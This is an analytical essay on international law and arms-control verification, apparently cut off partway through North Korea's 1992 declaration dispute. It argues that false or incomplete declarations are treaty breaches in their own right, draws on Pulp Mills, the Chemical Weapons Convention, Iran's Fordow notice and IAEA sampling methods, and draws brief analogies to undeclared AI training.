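# False declarations as treaty breaches in their own right: arms control cases and undeclared AI training

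## Reporting duties, prohibitions and the law of treaty breach

Arms control treaties usually combine a ban with a duty to report. A state promises not to do something, such as build nuclear weapons or deploy a certain class of missile, and submits a declaration, which is a formal list of its relevant sites, materials or activities. A verifier, which may be another state or an international body, then compares the list with whatever else it can learn. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations disarmament institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying.

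The declaration is meant to make the ban checkable, but the duty to declare also binds the state in its own right. A state that leaves a site off its list has broken the treaty, even if nobody shows that it built a weapon there. Iraq and Iran have both faced findings of this kind. The same approach could be used for AI training, since it might be as hard to prove that a government or company secretly trained a forbidden model as to prove that a state has a hidden weapons programme.

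Lawyers class the reporting duty as a procedural obligation, along with duties to notify, consult and give access. A substantive obligation is a duty to do, or not do, the thing the treaty is about.

### What a verifier has to prove

Suppose a treaty forbids a state to build a certain weapon and requires it to list every site where it keeps machine tools that could make the weapon's parts. Inspectors then learn of a workshop that has such tools but is not on the list.

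To show that the state broke the ban, the inspectors have to establish what went on in the workshop and why. The tools that cut weapon parts also cut pump housings. The state has had time to clear out the workshop, and the people who know its purpose work for the suspected government. If that government says the workshop made oil pump parts, the inspectors have to disprove this, perhaps from a few drawings and an odd purchase order.

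The reporting breach requires less proof. The inspectors have to show that the workshop existed and held the tools on the date the list covered, that the duty applied to such a site, and that the state did not list it. A photograph, a customs record or a visit may prove the first point, and anyone can check the third by reading the list. The second depends on the wording of the treaty, and a claim based on a loosely drafted duty will fail on that point. The inspectors don't have to prove purpose, so the omission would be a breach even if the story about oil pumps were true.

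A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything it had to include. A list that describes three workshops accurately but omits a fourth is correct but incomplete. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the places on the list, but to disprove completeness they have to find a place that is not on it. A declaration that is incorrect or incomplete is false, whether the state lied or made a clerical error. To call it deliberately false, the verifier must also prove intent, which removes much of the advantage in proof gained by treating a false declaration as a breach in its own right.

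Negotiators have also written bans that depend on visible facts rather than hidden purposes. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a missile defence of their whole territory. An early-warning radar and a radar that guides interceptors can look alike, so the treaty also required large early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. In the early 1980s the United States detected one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that did neither. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, conclude that Soviet planners chose the site for convenience and that the radar was unsuited to guiding interceptors. A charge that the Soviet Union was building a forbidden national defence would therefore have failed, rightly, but the United States could show that the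 radar broke the siting rule. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

Before that admission, Moscow argued that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and defined the country's "periphery" broadly enough to include Krasnoyarsk. Both arguments concerned the scope of the rule, which is also where the owner of an undeclared workshop would have the most room to argue. Podvig and Woolf caution that findings on compliance are almost always matters of judgment, sometimes political judgment, however clear the text is.

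### Responsibility without damage or intent

The general law on what counts as a breach favours reporting duties. Its standard statement is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a body of jurists that the United Nations set up to codify international law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Article 12 defines the breach as an act "not in conformity with what is required" by the obligation, so one identifies a breach by comparing what the state did with what it had to do.

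A state can be responsible for an omission just as it can for an action. The commission's example is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states. There is also no general requirement to show damage. If a treaty obliges its parties to enact a uniform law, a state that fails to enact it is in breach, and no other party has to show a loss.

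Intent, too, matters only where the particular obligation makes it matter. The Genocide Convention does so by defining genocide as certain acts "committed with intent to destroy" a group. A ban on making something "for weapons purposes" would likewise make the state's aims part of the breach. An ordinary duty to list sites has no such element, so on the International Law Commission's approach the act alone determines whether there is a breach. An honest mistake in a declaration is therefore still a breach, though the other parties may well treat it leniently. If drafters add the word "knowingly" to the duty, an honest mistake no longer breaches it.

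Attributing a false declaration to a state is fairly straightforward, because international law treats the state as a single person, whatever its internal divisions. The state therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its foreign ministry signed the declaration in good faith while its defence ministry hid a workshop. Nor can it use domestic law as an excuse. Even if a private firm owns the workshop, the duty to declare it can rest on the state, in which case the failure to declare it is the state's own.

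The International Law Commission put questions of evidence and proof "entirely outside" the scope of the articles, so how sure a verifier must be that the workshop existed depends on the treaty or the tribunal. The articles also don't cover whether a breach lets other parties stop performing the treaty, which the commission left to the law of treaties.

### When a reporting failure is a material breach

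Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), reprinted by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments, lets states terminate or suspend a treaty in response to a breach only if it is a "material breach". In a treaty between two states, the other party can then terminate the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. In a treaty among more states, the other parties can do so if they all agree. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and any party except the violator can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes the position of every party. This last provision suits disarmament treaties, because one state's cheating may remove every other state's reason for restraint.

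Article 60(3) defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or ...". The drafting history suggests that a reporting duty can be essential in this sense. When the International Law Commission prepared the article in the 1960s, it chose the word "material" over "fundamental" so that ancillary provisions could qualify too, if a party regarded them as essential to carrying out the treaty and might not have joined without them.

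A duty to declare sites fits that description well where the verifier has no other starting point. If inspectors may visit only listed sites, or if they measure a state's nuclear material against the quantities it first reported, a false declaration prevents them from checking anything else. A state that gave up its own weapons in reliance on those checks has lost much of what it bargained for. A duty to circulate an annual summary of figures that are already public does not fit the description, because nobody would think a treaty had failed if the summary came late.

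The wording, though, makes the importance of the provision decisive and sets no condition about the seriousness of the violation. Under a literal reading, a state that forgets to declare one storeroom commits a material breach if the article on declarations is essential. A tribunal seems very unlikely to let a party leave the treaty over that, but the text does not clearly rule it out. Drafters can avoid the argument by stating in the treaty which omissions count as material breaches. Even then, the right is risky to use, because a state that suspends an arms control treaty may free the violator from the treaty's limits and lose its own inspection rights.

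### The Pulp Mills case

The clearest judicial treatment of the two kinds of obligation is the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, which did not concern weapons.

The River Uruguay divides the two countries, and a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, governs how they share it. The statute set up a joint commission, known by its Spanish initials as CARU. A state planning works that could affect navigation, the river's regime or its water quality had to inform CARU, which had 30 days to make a preliminary judgement on whether the plan might cause the other state significant damage. If CARU thought it might, or could not decide, the planning state had to notify its neighbour and supply the technical data. The neighbour had 180 days to respond, and if it objected, the two states had another 180 days to negotiate.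 Separate articles required both states to protect the river from pollution.

Two foreign companies wanted to build pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank, near the town of Fray Bentos. The Spanish firm ENCE applied first. CARU asked Uruguay for the environmental assessment in October 2002 and again in April 2003, received only a summary for public release, and asked twice more for further information. Uruguay still authorised the mill on 9 October 2003. It authorised the second mill, owned by the Finnish firm Botnia, on 14 February 2005 without first sending CARU any documents. ENCE later gave up its site. Botnia's mill, which Payne (2010) describes in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* as one of the largest in the world, began operating in November 2007.

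Argentina had by then gone to court, alleging that Uruguay had bypassed the whole procedure and that Botnia's mill was polluting the river. It also argued that the obligations were indivisible, so that a breach of the procedure was automatically a breach of the duty to protect the river. Uruguay replied that the judges had to examine each kind of obligation separately.

The International Court of Justice sided with Uruguay on this point. It accepted that the procedure served to prevent harm, but it held that states must "answer for those obligations separately". A state must therefore follow the procedure even if it keeps the river clean, and failing to do so does not in itself mean that it has polluted the river. The court also remarked that the substantive duties were often worded broadly, while the procedural ones were narrower and more specific.

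That specificity decided the first claim. Both governments agreed that the mills were large enough to fall under the duty to inform CARU, but they disagreed about when the duty arose. Uruguay maintained that it could wait until it had full technical data, even if that was after the first environmental authorisation. The judges held that the duty arose once the plan was developed enough for a preliminary assessment, and in any case before that authorisation. They could then decide the claim largely by comparing dates.

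Uruguay's other defences failed. It argued that the companies had themselves told CARU about the mills, but the duty to inform lay with the state, and a private firm could not fulfil it. Uruguay also relied on an understanding between the two foreign ministers in March 2004, but it had never sent the information it promised there. It committed a further breach by allowing construction to start before the negotiations ended. The court found against Uruguay by thirteen votes to one, and the dissenter was the judge Uruguay had appointed for the case. The finding also covered the ENCE mill, which was never built and so never discharged anything into the river.

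To succeed in its pollution claim, Argentina had to prove that the mill had caused the harm. Its scientists had found nonylphenols, an industrial pollutant, in the water near the mill. Botnia's officials swore that the mill had never used the chemicals that produce nonylphenols, and the judges saw no clear evidence linking the pollutant to the mill. Argentina also cited a fish with raised levels of dioxins. Uruguay answered that the species migrates widely and that many other factories stand along the river. The International Court of Justice found no conclusive evidence of harm and ruled, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations.

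The dissents show how much that second result depended on the court's handling of the scientific evidence. *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) called that handling flawed and said the court should have appointed its own experts or had the parties' experts cross-examined. The two judges said they could not assess the evidence either way. Yet both had voted with the majority on the procedural breach, which required no such expertise. *Dissenting opinion Judge ad hoc Vinuesa* objected to separating the two categories at all, arguing that the statute did not give them different legal effects.

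Argentina wanted the mill dismantled, compensation for losses in tourism and farming, and guarantees that Uruguay would follow the procedure in future. The judges refused all three and held that their declaration of the breach was sufficient satisfaction. The procedural breaches were over, so there was nothing to order Uruguay to stop. Dismantling the mill would not have been an appropriate remedy for a failure to consult, because the statute left Uruguay free to build without Argentina's consent once the negotiating period had expired, and the judges had found no pollution. They denied compensation because there was no substantive breach, and guarantees because a court presumes that a state will act in good faith after a ruling against it.

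The court's reasoning would carry over only partly to an undeclared weapons workshop, because two of its reasons depend on the river statute. A weapons ban does not lapse after a period of talks, and an undeclared site can remain undeclared, so the breach may still be going on when the case is heard. The harder problem would remain. If the only proven breach is an omission from a declaration, the obvious remedy is to correct the declaration, and a state that expects nothing worse has little reason to be honest at the start. Such a state may also hope that nobody finds the workshop, whereas Uruguay had hidden nothing, and CARU's own advisers had attended public hearings on both mills.

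UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that verification deters better when violations are likely to bring sanctions or some other response. General international law provides little response to a reporting failure alone, but it lets states set their own consequences by treaty. The International Law Commission's rules are mostly residual, meaning they apply where a treaty has not set the consequences of its breach. Argentina and Uruguay had set none for a government's failure to tell CARU about a mill it had approved.

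## Writing the duty so that an omission is a breach

States that want a reporting failure to have consequences first need a duty whose breach a verifier can show. Uruguay was able to argue about when it had to inform CARU because the river statute left the timing open. Drafters can prevent many such disputes by specifying what a state must list, the minimum size that must be listed, how far back the list must go, and when it is due.

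Two existing texts illustrate most of the choices. Under the 1974 safeguards agreement between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Iran declares its nuclear material and the agency checks the declaration, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires. *Article III* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees, sets out what each member must declare.

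### What to list, and from what size

A reporting duty is easiest to enforce when it covers things an inspector can see. But Article III also covers laboratories and test sites that a state has used "primarily for development of chemical weapons". To show that a state wrongly omitted such a laboratory, inspectors have to prove its main purpose, which a reporting duty is supposed to make unnecessary. A duty to list every laboratory that handles certain chemicals would remove the problem, but it would also cover many universities and paint makers.

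Other parts of Article III leave less room for omissions. They cover weapons in "any place under its jurisdiction or control", so a government can't leave out a stockpile because a private company or a foreign army owns it. The article also requires each state to declare whether it has any chemical weapons. To keep a stockpile secret, a state therefore has to deny it in writing, and it can't later claim that it failed to report the stockpile because it misunderstood who had to report.

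A size threshold exempts small users from reporting and leaves the verifier fewer reports to check. But it also means that finding undeclared material is not enough to prove a breach, because the verifier must show that the quantity exceeded the threshold. Thresholds also give evaders a reason to split their holdings, and reporting thresholds for AI training have the same problem.

Iran's safeguards agreement deals with the splitting of material into small lots by setting one limit for the whole country. Iran can ask the IAEA to exempt up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. The amount of uranium counted depends on its enrichment, which is the share of the isotope uranium-235. At 20% or more, uranium counts as its weight times its enrichment, and below 20%, as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. Five kilograms at 20% would use up the whole allowance,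 as would 80 kilograms at 5%. Separate limits apply to less sensitive material, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium.

Iran has to request these exemptions, so its report would be incomplete if it left out a small quantity without an exemption. If quantities below a threshold were exempt automatically, the same omission would be lawful. The agreement does exclude some material outright, including anything still in mining or ore processing.

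A chemical's weight alone is a poor guide to its danger. UNIDIR and VERTIC explain that negotiators could not track every chemical with a possible use in weapons, so they sorted the problem chemicals into three schedules with different levels of checking. The convention's definition of a production facility, as reproduced by India's national authority, NACWC, covers equipment for making any Schedule 1 chemical. It covers equipment for making other potential weapons chemicals only if those chemicals have no permitted use above one tonne a year.

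### How far back the list must go

A declaration may cover only what a state holds on a given date. Iran's first report to the IAEA had to describe the nuclear material it had on the last day of the month in which the agreement took effect, and Iran had thirty days to send it. A government can compile such a report by counting what is in its stores, and a state with an embarrassing past can join without disclosing it. But if inspectors later find traces of unlisted material, they have to show that the material was still there on the reporting date to prove the report false.

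Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has to declare every chemical weapon it has sent or received since 1 January 1946 and every production facility it has had since then, including those it has demolished. Verifiers can use this history to work out where old weapons went. Governments may struggle to provide it because records have been destroyed or the officials who knew the history have died. The drafters made one concession, which allows a state to leave out weapons that have been buried on its territory since before 1977 or were dumped at sea before 1985.

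This look-back allowed the United States to find Iran in violation over a shipment that predated Iran's membership by ten years. In a report to Congress on 20 November 2018, it found that Iran had failed to declare chemical weapons sent to Libya. The United States' *Condition (10)(C) Report* (2019) repeats the finding and dates the shipment to 1987, during Libya's war with Chad. The convention has bound Iran only since 3 December 1997, according to the United States' *Compliance With the Convention* (2018). The shipment therefore could not have violated the convention's ban on transfers, but omitting it from Iran's 1998 and 1999 declarations could violate Article III.

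The evidence came to light in 2011, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, when Libya declared 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs filled with sulfur mustard, a blistering agent. Libya did not say where they came from. The Iran Primer (2018) reprints remarks in which Kenneth Ward, the American ambassador to the OPCW, pointed to Farsi writing on the boxes that held the shells. The writing is fair evidence of where the shells were packed and weaker evidence of who delivered them, although Article III also covers indirect transfers. The American report adds that Iran never answered an OPCW request for information. The December 2012 request went to all members and invited any with information to contact Libya.

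As late as March 2018, the United States referred only to "reports" of the shipment and said it could not certify Iran's declaration. The 2019 report cites nothing about the shells from after 2012. Judging by the public record, the move to a formal finding seems to reflect a change in how much proof the United States required more than any new discovery. Without identifying a plant, the United States also inferred from the shells and other munitions found in Iraq that Iran must once have had a plant for filling them, which Iran should also have declared.

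Iran (2018) called the accusations baseless in its formal reply but did not discuss the Libyan shells. It accused the United States of failing to declare chemical weapons abandoned in Vietnam, a declaration that Article III also requires. Because the duty reaches back to 1946, any state with a long military history is exposed to such charges. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council that Iran was still violating its declaration obligations. Iran (2025) answered that hundreds of OPCW inspections had confirmed that its activities were peaceful, but inspections of working chemical plants can't establish what Iran shipped in 1987.

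### When the report falls due: Code 3.1 and Fordow

Iran's safeguards agreement leaves the deadline for reporting a new nuclear facility to more detailed rules called the Subsidiary Arrangements. The 1976 version of the relevant rule, Code 3.1, normally required Iran to send design information at least 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. The modified version requires preliminary information "as soon as the decision to construct or to authorize construction has been taken".

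The old rule lets a state settle its plans before it reports them. It also keeps a plant's location secret for longer, which matters to a government that fears an air strike. But inspectors who find a half-built secret plant have not found a breach, because the owner can reply that the report is not yet due. *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton 2009) explains that the old rule also gave the IAEA too little time to prepare safeguards, which is why the agency changed the code in the early 1990s. The new rule removes the owner's excuse, but it depends on the date of a decision, which inspectors can't observe directly. They can only show that construction had begun and infer that someone approved it earlier.

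On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. Inspectors who visited in October found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Construction was well advanced, but Iran had not yet installed any centrifuges and said it had brought in no nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran said its atomic energy organisation received the site in the second half of 2007, as a backup in case of a military attack on its main plant at Natanz, and that the new plant would start operating in 2011.

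Given those dates, the old rule did not require a report until the middle of 2010 at the earliest, so Iran had reported early. Under the modified rule, its report was at least twenty months late. Whether Iran was in breach therefore depended on which version bound it.

Iran had accepted the modified version by letter in February 2003. On 29 March 2007, five days after a new Security Council resolution on its nuclear programme, it announced that it had "suspended" the change, which its parliament had never ratified, and would return to the 1976 text. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) records the agency's answer that Iran could not change the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, because Article 39 of the safeguards agreement requires changes to be made "by agreement" between the two sides, and that the agreement provides no way to suspend them.

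Acton found the argument about ratification absurd, because Iran had not asked its parliament to ratify the original arrangements either, or the regular changes to them since. He added that Iran was in breach even by its own argument if it had decided to build Fordow before March 2007. The evidence on that point was inconclusive. Other governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006, and satellite images showed construction resuming that year. But the Institute for Science and International Security (2009), a Washington research group, cautioned that tunnel entrances visible up to June 2006 may have been unrelated to enrichment at that stage. The IAEA did not need to settle the date, because it held that the modified code had applied throughout. It could accept Iran's chronology and still conclude that the notice was "inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements".

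The best reply to that conclusion came from a law professor, Joyner (2010), who questioned in *The Qom Enrichment Facility* whether the Subsidiary Arrangements are binding. Changes to the arrangements don't need domestic approval, as changes to the safeguards agreement do, which suggested to him that Iran had regarded the arrangements as working guidelines. If the arrangements aren't binding, the only binding deadline is the one in Article 42 of the agreement, which calls for information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and no material had arrived.

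Joyner's reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of Article 42, which provides that the Subsidiary Arrangements "shall" specify the time limits for new facilities. It is hard to see why a binding agreement would leave its deadlines to a document with no legal force. Still, the IAEA's lawyers had conceded part of Joyner's point six months before Iran disclosed Fordow. Their *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), on two other Iranian sites, called Iran's conduct inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements but found it "difficult to conclude" that following the old code breached the safeguards agreement as such. For some 22 years, the IAEA had accepted that the old code satisfied Article 42.

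Drafters could have avoided most of this dispute by putting the deadline in the agreement itself, or by stating that the detailed rules are as binding as the agreement and that neither side can suspend them on its own. Putting the deadline in the agreement makes it harder to improve later, while the second option keeps the flexibility that let the IAEA tighten Code 3.1 through an exchange of letters.

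The disagreement continued after the Fordow case. The Security Council's Resolution 1929 of 2010 required Iran to apply the modified code (UN Security Council, 2011). Iran later argued that the code was one of the voluntary measures in the 2015 nuclear deal, and that it had stopped applying those measures in February 2021 (state news agency IRNA, 2024). The IAEA's governing board rejected that position in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), calling the code a legal obligation that Iran had accepted in 2003. The dispute has little practical effect for now because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the IAEA has done almost no safeguards work in Iran since the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026.

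### Updates, corrections and intent

A list goes out of date, and a state that acquires something after its first declaration can leave it undeclared without committing a breach unless the text requires updates. Iran's agreement with the IAEA requires it to report changes in its nuclear material within thirty days after the end of the month in which they occurred or came to light. Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to update its declaration of riot control chemicals within thirty days of any change. That allowed the United States to accuse Iran of failing to declare CR, an irritant that Iran has marketed since 2012. However, the duty covers only chemicals that a state "holds for riot control purposes", and the public American evidence consists of advertising and trade-fair leaflets for sprays and grenades. Frequent updates make a declaration more useful, but they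 also give a state more deadlines to miss.

Accounts that change every month will contain mistakes, so the safeguards agreement bases the reports on the data available at the time and lets Iran correct them later. An unrestricted right of correction encourages a state to admit errors, but it also lets a cheating state wait until inspectors find the missing item and then "correct" the report. A drafter could prevent this by ending the right once the verifier has asked about the item. The state would then need a discreet way to come forward. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recommends raising compliance concerns early and, where possible, in confidence, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public.

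Drafters can leave the word "knowingly" out of the duty so that the verifier does not have to prove that the state lied. Others can then consider what the state knew when they decide how to respond. A more lenient duty would require only "available" information, as Article III does for old and abandoned weapons. This excuses a state whose archives are gone, but the verifier then has to show what the archives contained.

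The last choice is whether to state that an omission is itself a breach, as the Security Council did for Iraq in Resolution 1441. Article III has no such sentence, and the duty binds without one, but an explicit clause would make clear how seriously the parties must take a failure. Under Iran's agreement, the governing board may report Iran to the Security Council if the agency can't verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The IAEA's lawyers advised that "non-compliance" has only its ordinary meaning and doesn't oblige the board to take any particular action. The board can therefore overlook a trivial omission, or a serious one if its members prefer not to act. A clause limited to omissions above a stated quantity would reduce that discretion while still letting the board overlook minor ones.

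### Broad lists and innocent errors

Even states with nothing to hide can breach a simple duty. Tonga's first declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention were due in July 2003, and the United States noted that the OPCW still had not received them fourteen years later. Tonga had failed to meet the same article as Iran, but the American report included Iran, Russia and Syria, and not Tonga, among the states it could not certify as compliant. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that governments that regard each other as enemies are less forgiving, because they may see even a small or unintentional violation as dangerous.

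Broadening the list makes this problem worse. Suppose a country has 2,000 workshops with machine tools that could make weapon parts, 20 of them large, and its officials overlook one workshop in every hundred. If the treaty covers only the large workshops, officials will probably list them all, but the government can lawfully hide a weapons project in a small one. Covering all 2,000 makes hiding the project a breach, but officials will also leave out about 20 harmless workshops by mistake. Inspectors who found every unlisted workshop would then have about 21 breaches, and they would have to investigate what each workshop was for to find the weapons project.

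## Finding that a declaration is false

Inspectors can't argue that a workshop should have been declared until they know it exists. A declaration helps them by committing the government to one account. Without one, the government can wait to see what the inspectors know and then choose an explanation that fits. If the government has declared that a plant ran only in 1990, a sample from 1989 contradicts that account, and the government has to reconcile any new explanation with its declaration.

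Detailed declarations are easier to contradict than vague ones because their figures have to be consistent with each other. For example, the amount of plutonium a state can extract depends on how much fuel it took out of its reactor and how long the fuel had been inside, so a government that understates its plutonium also has to falsify its fuel records to match.

A mismatch between a declaration and other evidence is at first only a discrepancy. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that states often make mistakes in their reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up (IAEA, 1993). Ifft explains in *Witness for the Prosecution* that inspection teams may identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a judgement may need information that no single visit can supply.

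### Checking what is on the list

The basic check on a declared stock of nuclear material is the material balance, which compares the records with a physical count:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 250. It should have 450 kilograms left. If inspectors count 446, four kilograms are unaccounted for.

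Those four kilograms may not be missing, because every figure in the sum has a measurement error. By the usual test, described in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a gap is significant only if it lies more than two or three standard deviations from zero. A gap of four kilograms is not significant if the combined error has a standard deviation of three kilograms, but it is if the standard deviation is one kilogram. The plant's operator would then need to explain it.

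A wide margin spares honest operators false alarms but makes theft harder to detect. With a standard deviation of three kilograms and an alarm set at nine, a real loss of eight kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, would go unnoticed about 63% of the time. Repeating the measurements reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a badly calibrated scale.

A material balance mainly tests whether a declaration is correct. It is a weak test of whether the declaration is complete, because material that was never recorded creates no discrepancy in the accounts. Compute accounting, which would compare the work an AI cluster could have done with the work its owner declared, has the same limitation for clusters nobody knows about.

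Inspectors rarely have time to measure every item, so they choose some at random. Suppose a fraction f of the entries on a long list is false, and inspectors check n of them. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true entry, so the chance that all n do so is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the entries are false, inspectors who check 60 at random will find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. That holds whether the list has 2,000 entries or 200,000, so a small sample is enough when cheating is widespread. Sampling works much less well against a government that falsifies only a few entries. If 1% are false, 60 checks have only a 45% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 300 to reach 95%. If only one entry in a list of 1,000 is false, 60 checks have a 6% chance of finding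 it.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a false entry when they check it. If they recognise only half of the false entries they check, the effective value of f halves, and the 95% in the first example falls to 78%.

For nuclear material, the IAEA starts from the quantity it wants to protect. Its formula for the number of items to check is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the risk the agency will accept of missing the cheating, and D is the number of items a state would have to empty to obtain the quantity in question. If a store holds 400 containers with one kilogram of plutonium in each, a state that wants eight kilograms has to empty eight of them, so D is 8. The agency commonly aims for a detection chance of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case, which here would require 12, 34 or 101 checks.

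An operator might instead take 20 grams from every container. The declaration would then be false for any container the inspectors chose, but a quick radiation test would probably not detect a 2% shortfall. The agency therefore divides its sample among several methods, using quick tests to find large shortfalls and more precise measurements to find small ones.

These figures don't apply to a site missing from the list. Inspectors sample only from the sites the state declared, so they can't select an omitted site, however many checks they make.

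In its annual conclusions, the IAEA treats the correctness of a state's declarations separately from their completeness. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61, it drew that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities. All 136 states had accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and access than a safeguards agreement alone.

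### Finding what the list leaves out

To test completeness, inspectors need evidence that the declaring state did not compile. They can then work backwards from that evidence to the declaration.

Suppliers' records allow the most direct comparison. If a foreign manufacturer sold a country 40 machine tools and the declared workshops contain 37, the government has to account for the other three. Inspectors can also draw invoices at random from the seller's files and look for each machine in the declaration. These checks cover only recorded sales, so they can miss machines that a state smuggled in or built itself.

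A Danish tax experiment gives some idea of how much an independent record matters. A tax return is also a declaration, and for some kinds of income the tax authority receives a separate report from a third party, such as an employer or a bank. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported.

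The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. The letters and the earlier audits led people to report more of the income that only they could report. Neither changed the reporting of income with a third-party record, where there was little evasion to deter.

The experiment assigned audits and letters at random, but not third-party reporting. Some of the gap between the two kinds of income may therefore reflect differences between employees and the self-employed, and audits can miss cash income that left no trace. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that outside records account for much of the accurate reporting that people tend to credit to honesty or fear of inspection. This applies to treaties only where the record is outside the state's control. A Danish employer has its own duty to report wages, whereas a government can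 order its customs office to alter a file, and a foreign supplier may be helping the state hide the activity.

Satellite images can reveal a building that a state has not listed. Because governments and companies keep old images, analysts can also see what a site looked like before anyone thought of hiding it. But images seldom show what happens inside a building. The best ones often belong to intelligence services, which don't want to reveal their capabilities. Ifft suggests that these services could point inspectors towards a suspicious place without explaining how they found it, although he accepts that such hints are less convincing.

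Environmental sampling can test both correctness and completeness. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the dust to a laboratory, which can identify traces of nuclear material. At a declared plant, the dust may show that operators processed material they did not report. Elsewhere, it may show that nuclear material was present at a site the state never listed, as uranium particles did in Iran. A particle alone does not show how much material was there, and it may have arrived on second-hand equipment.

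Defectors can identify a hidden site and explain its purpose, which images and dust samples often cannot do. But defectors may exaggerate to seem useful, or repeat rumours about work they never saw, so inspectors do best to treat their stories as leads.

The state's own later statements are harder to dismiss. If a government declares one production run and later admits to two, at least one account is wrong, and inspectors can establish that without a laboratory or an informant. A later statement can be evidence that the declaration was incorrect, if it corrects an entry, or incomplete, if it discloses an omission.

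A liar who can defeat one of these methods may not be able to defeat them all. UNIDIR and VERTIC use "synergy" to mean that several sources together can reveal more than each would separately, and they add that this makes detection harder for a violator to predict.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its initial report on its nuclear material. The dispute that followed concerned a small reactor at Yongbyon and a nearby plant that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. Technicians can then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium. This process, called reprocessing, leaves radioactive waste.

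North Korean officials said the plant had reprocessed fuel in only one campaign, in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods. They put the yield at about 100 grams of plutonium. That is too little for even a crude bomb, according to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994).

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes where workers had handled freshly separated plutonium. By July 1992 the results had begun to conflict with the report.

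The dates inferred from material in the glove boxes did not match the declaration. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is approximately 2^(t/14.3) − 1. Material tested in mid-1992 would therefore contain about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 if workers had purified it one year earlier, 10 if two years earlier, and 16 if three years earlier. Albright reports that the IAEA's measurements pointed to separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

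The waste did not match the plutonium either. Reprocessing barely separates the isotopes of plutonium because it is a chemical process, so the traces left in the waste should have had the same isotopic mix as the product. Instead, the share of plutonium-240 differed, which suggested the waste and the product came from different fuel. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer, or more intensely, than North Korea had declared. Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to "two gloves which don't match", and said there should be two more gloves somewhere.

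North Korea replied that old waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

The IAEA looked for the missing waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

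In the autumn of 1992, the agency received American satellite images of two suspicious places at Yongbyon. One resembled a waste store near a Soviet-supplied reactor in Iraq. Later images showed that North Korea had covered it with earth, removed the road and planted trees. The other was a building about 150 metres from the reprocessing plant. Older images showed that it had two storeys, and showed trenches that could have held pipes from the plant. Workers had since piled earth around the lower storey so that the building looked as if it had only one. Two IAEA officials had visited it in September, before the agency received the images, and had seen only some military equipment.

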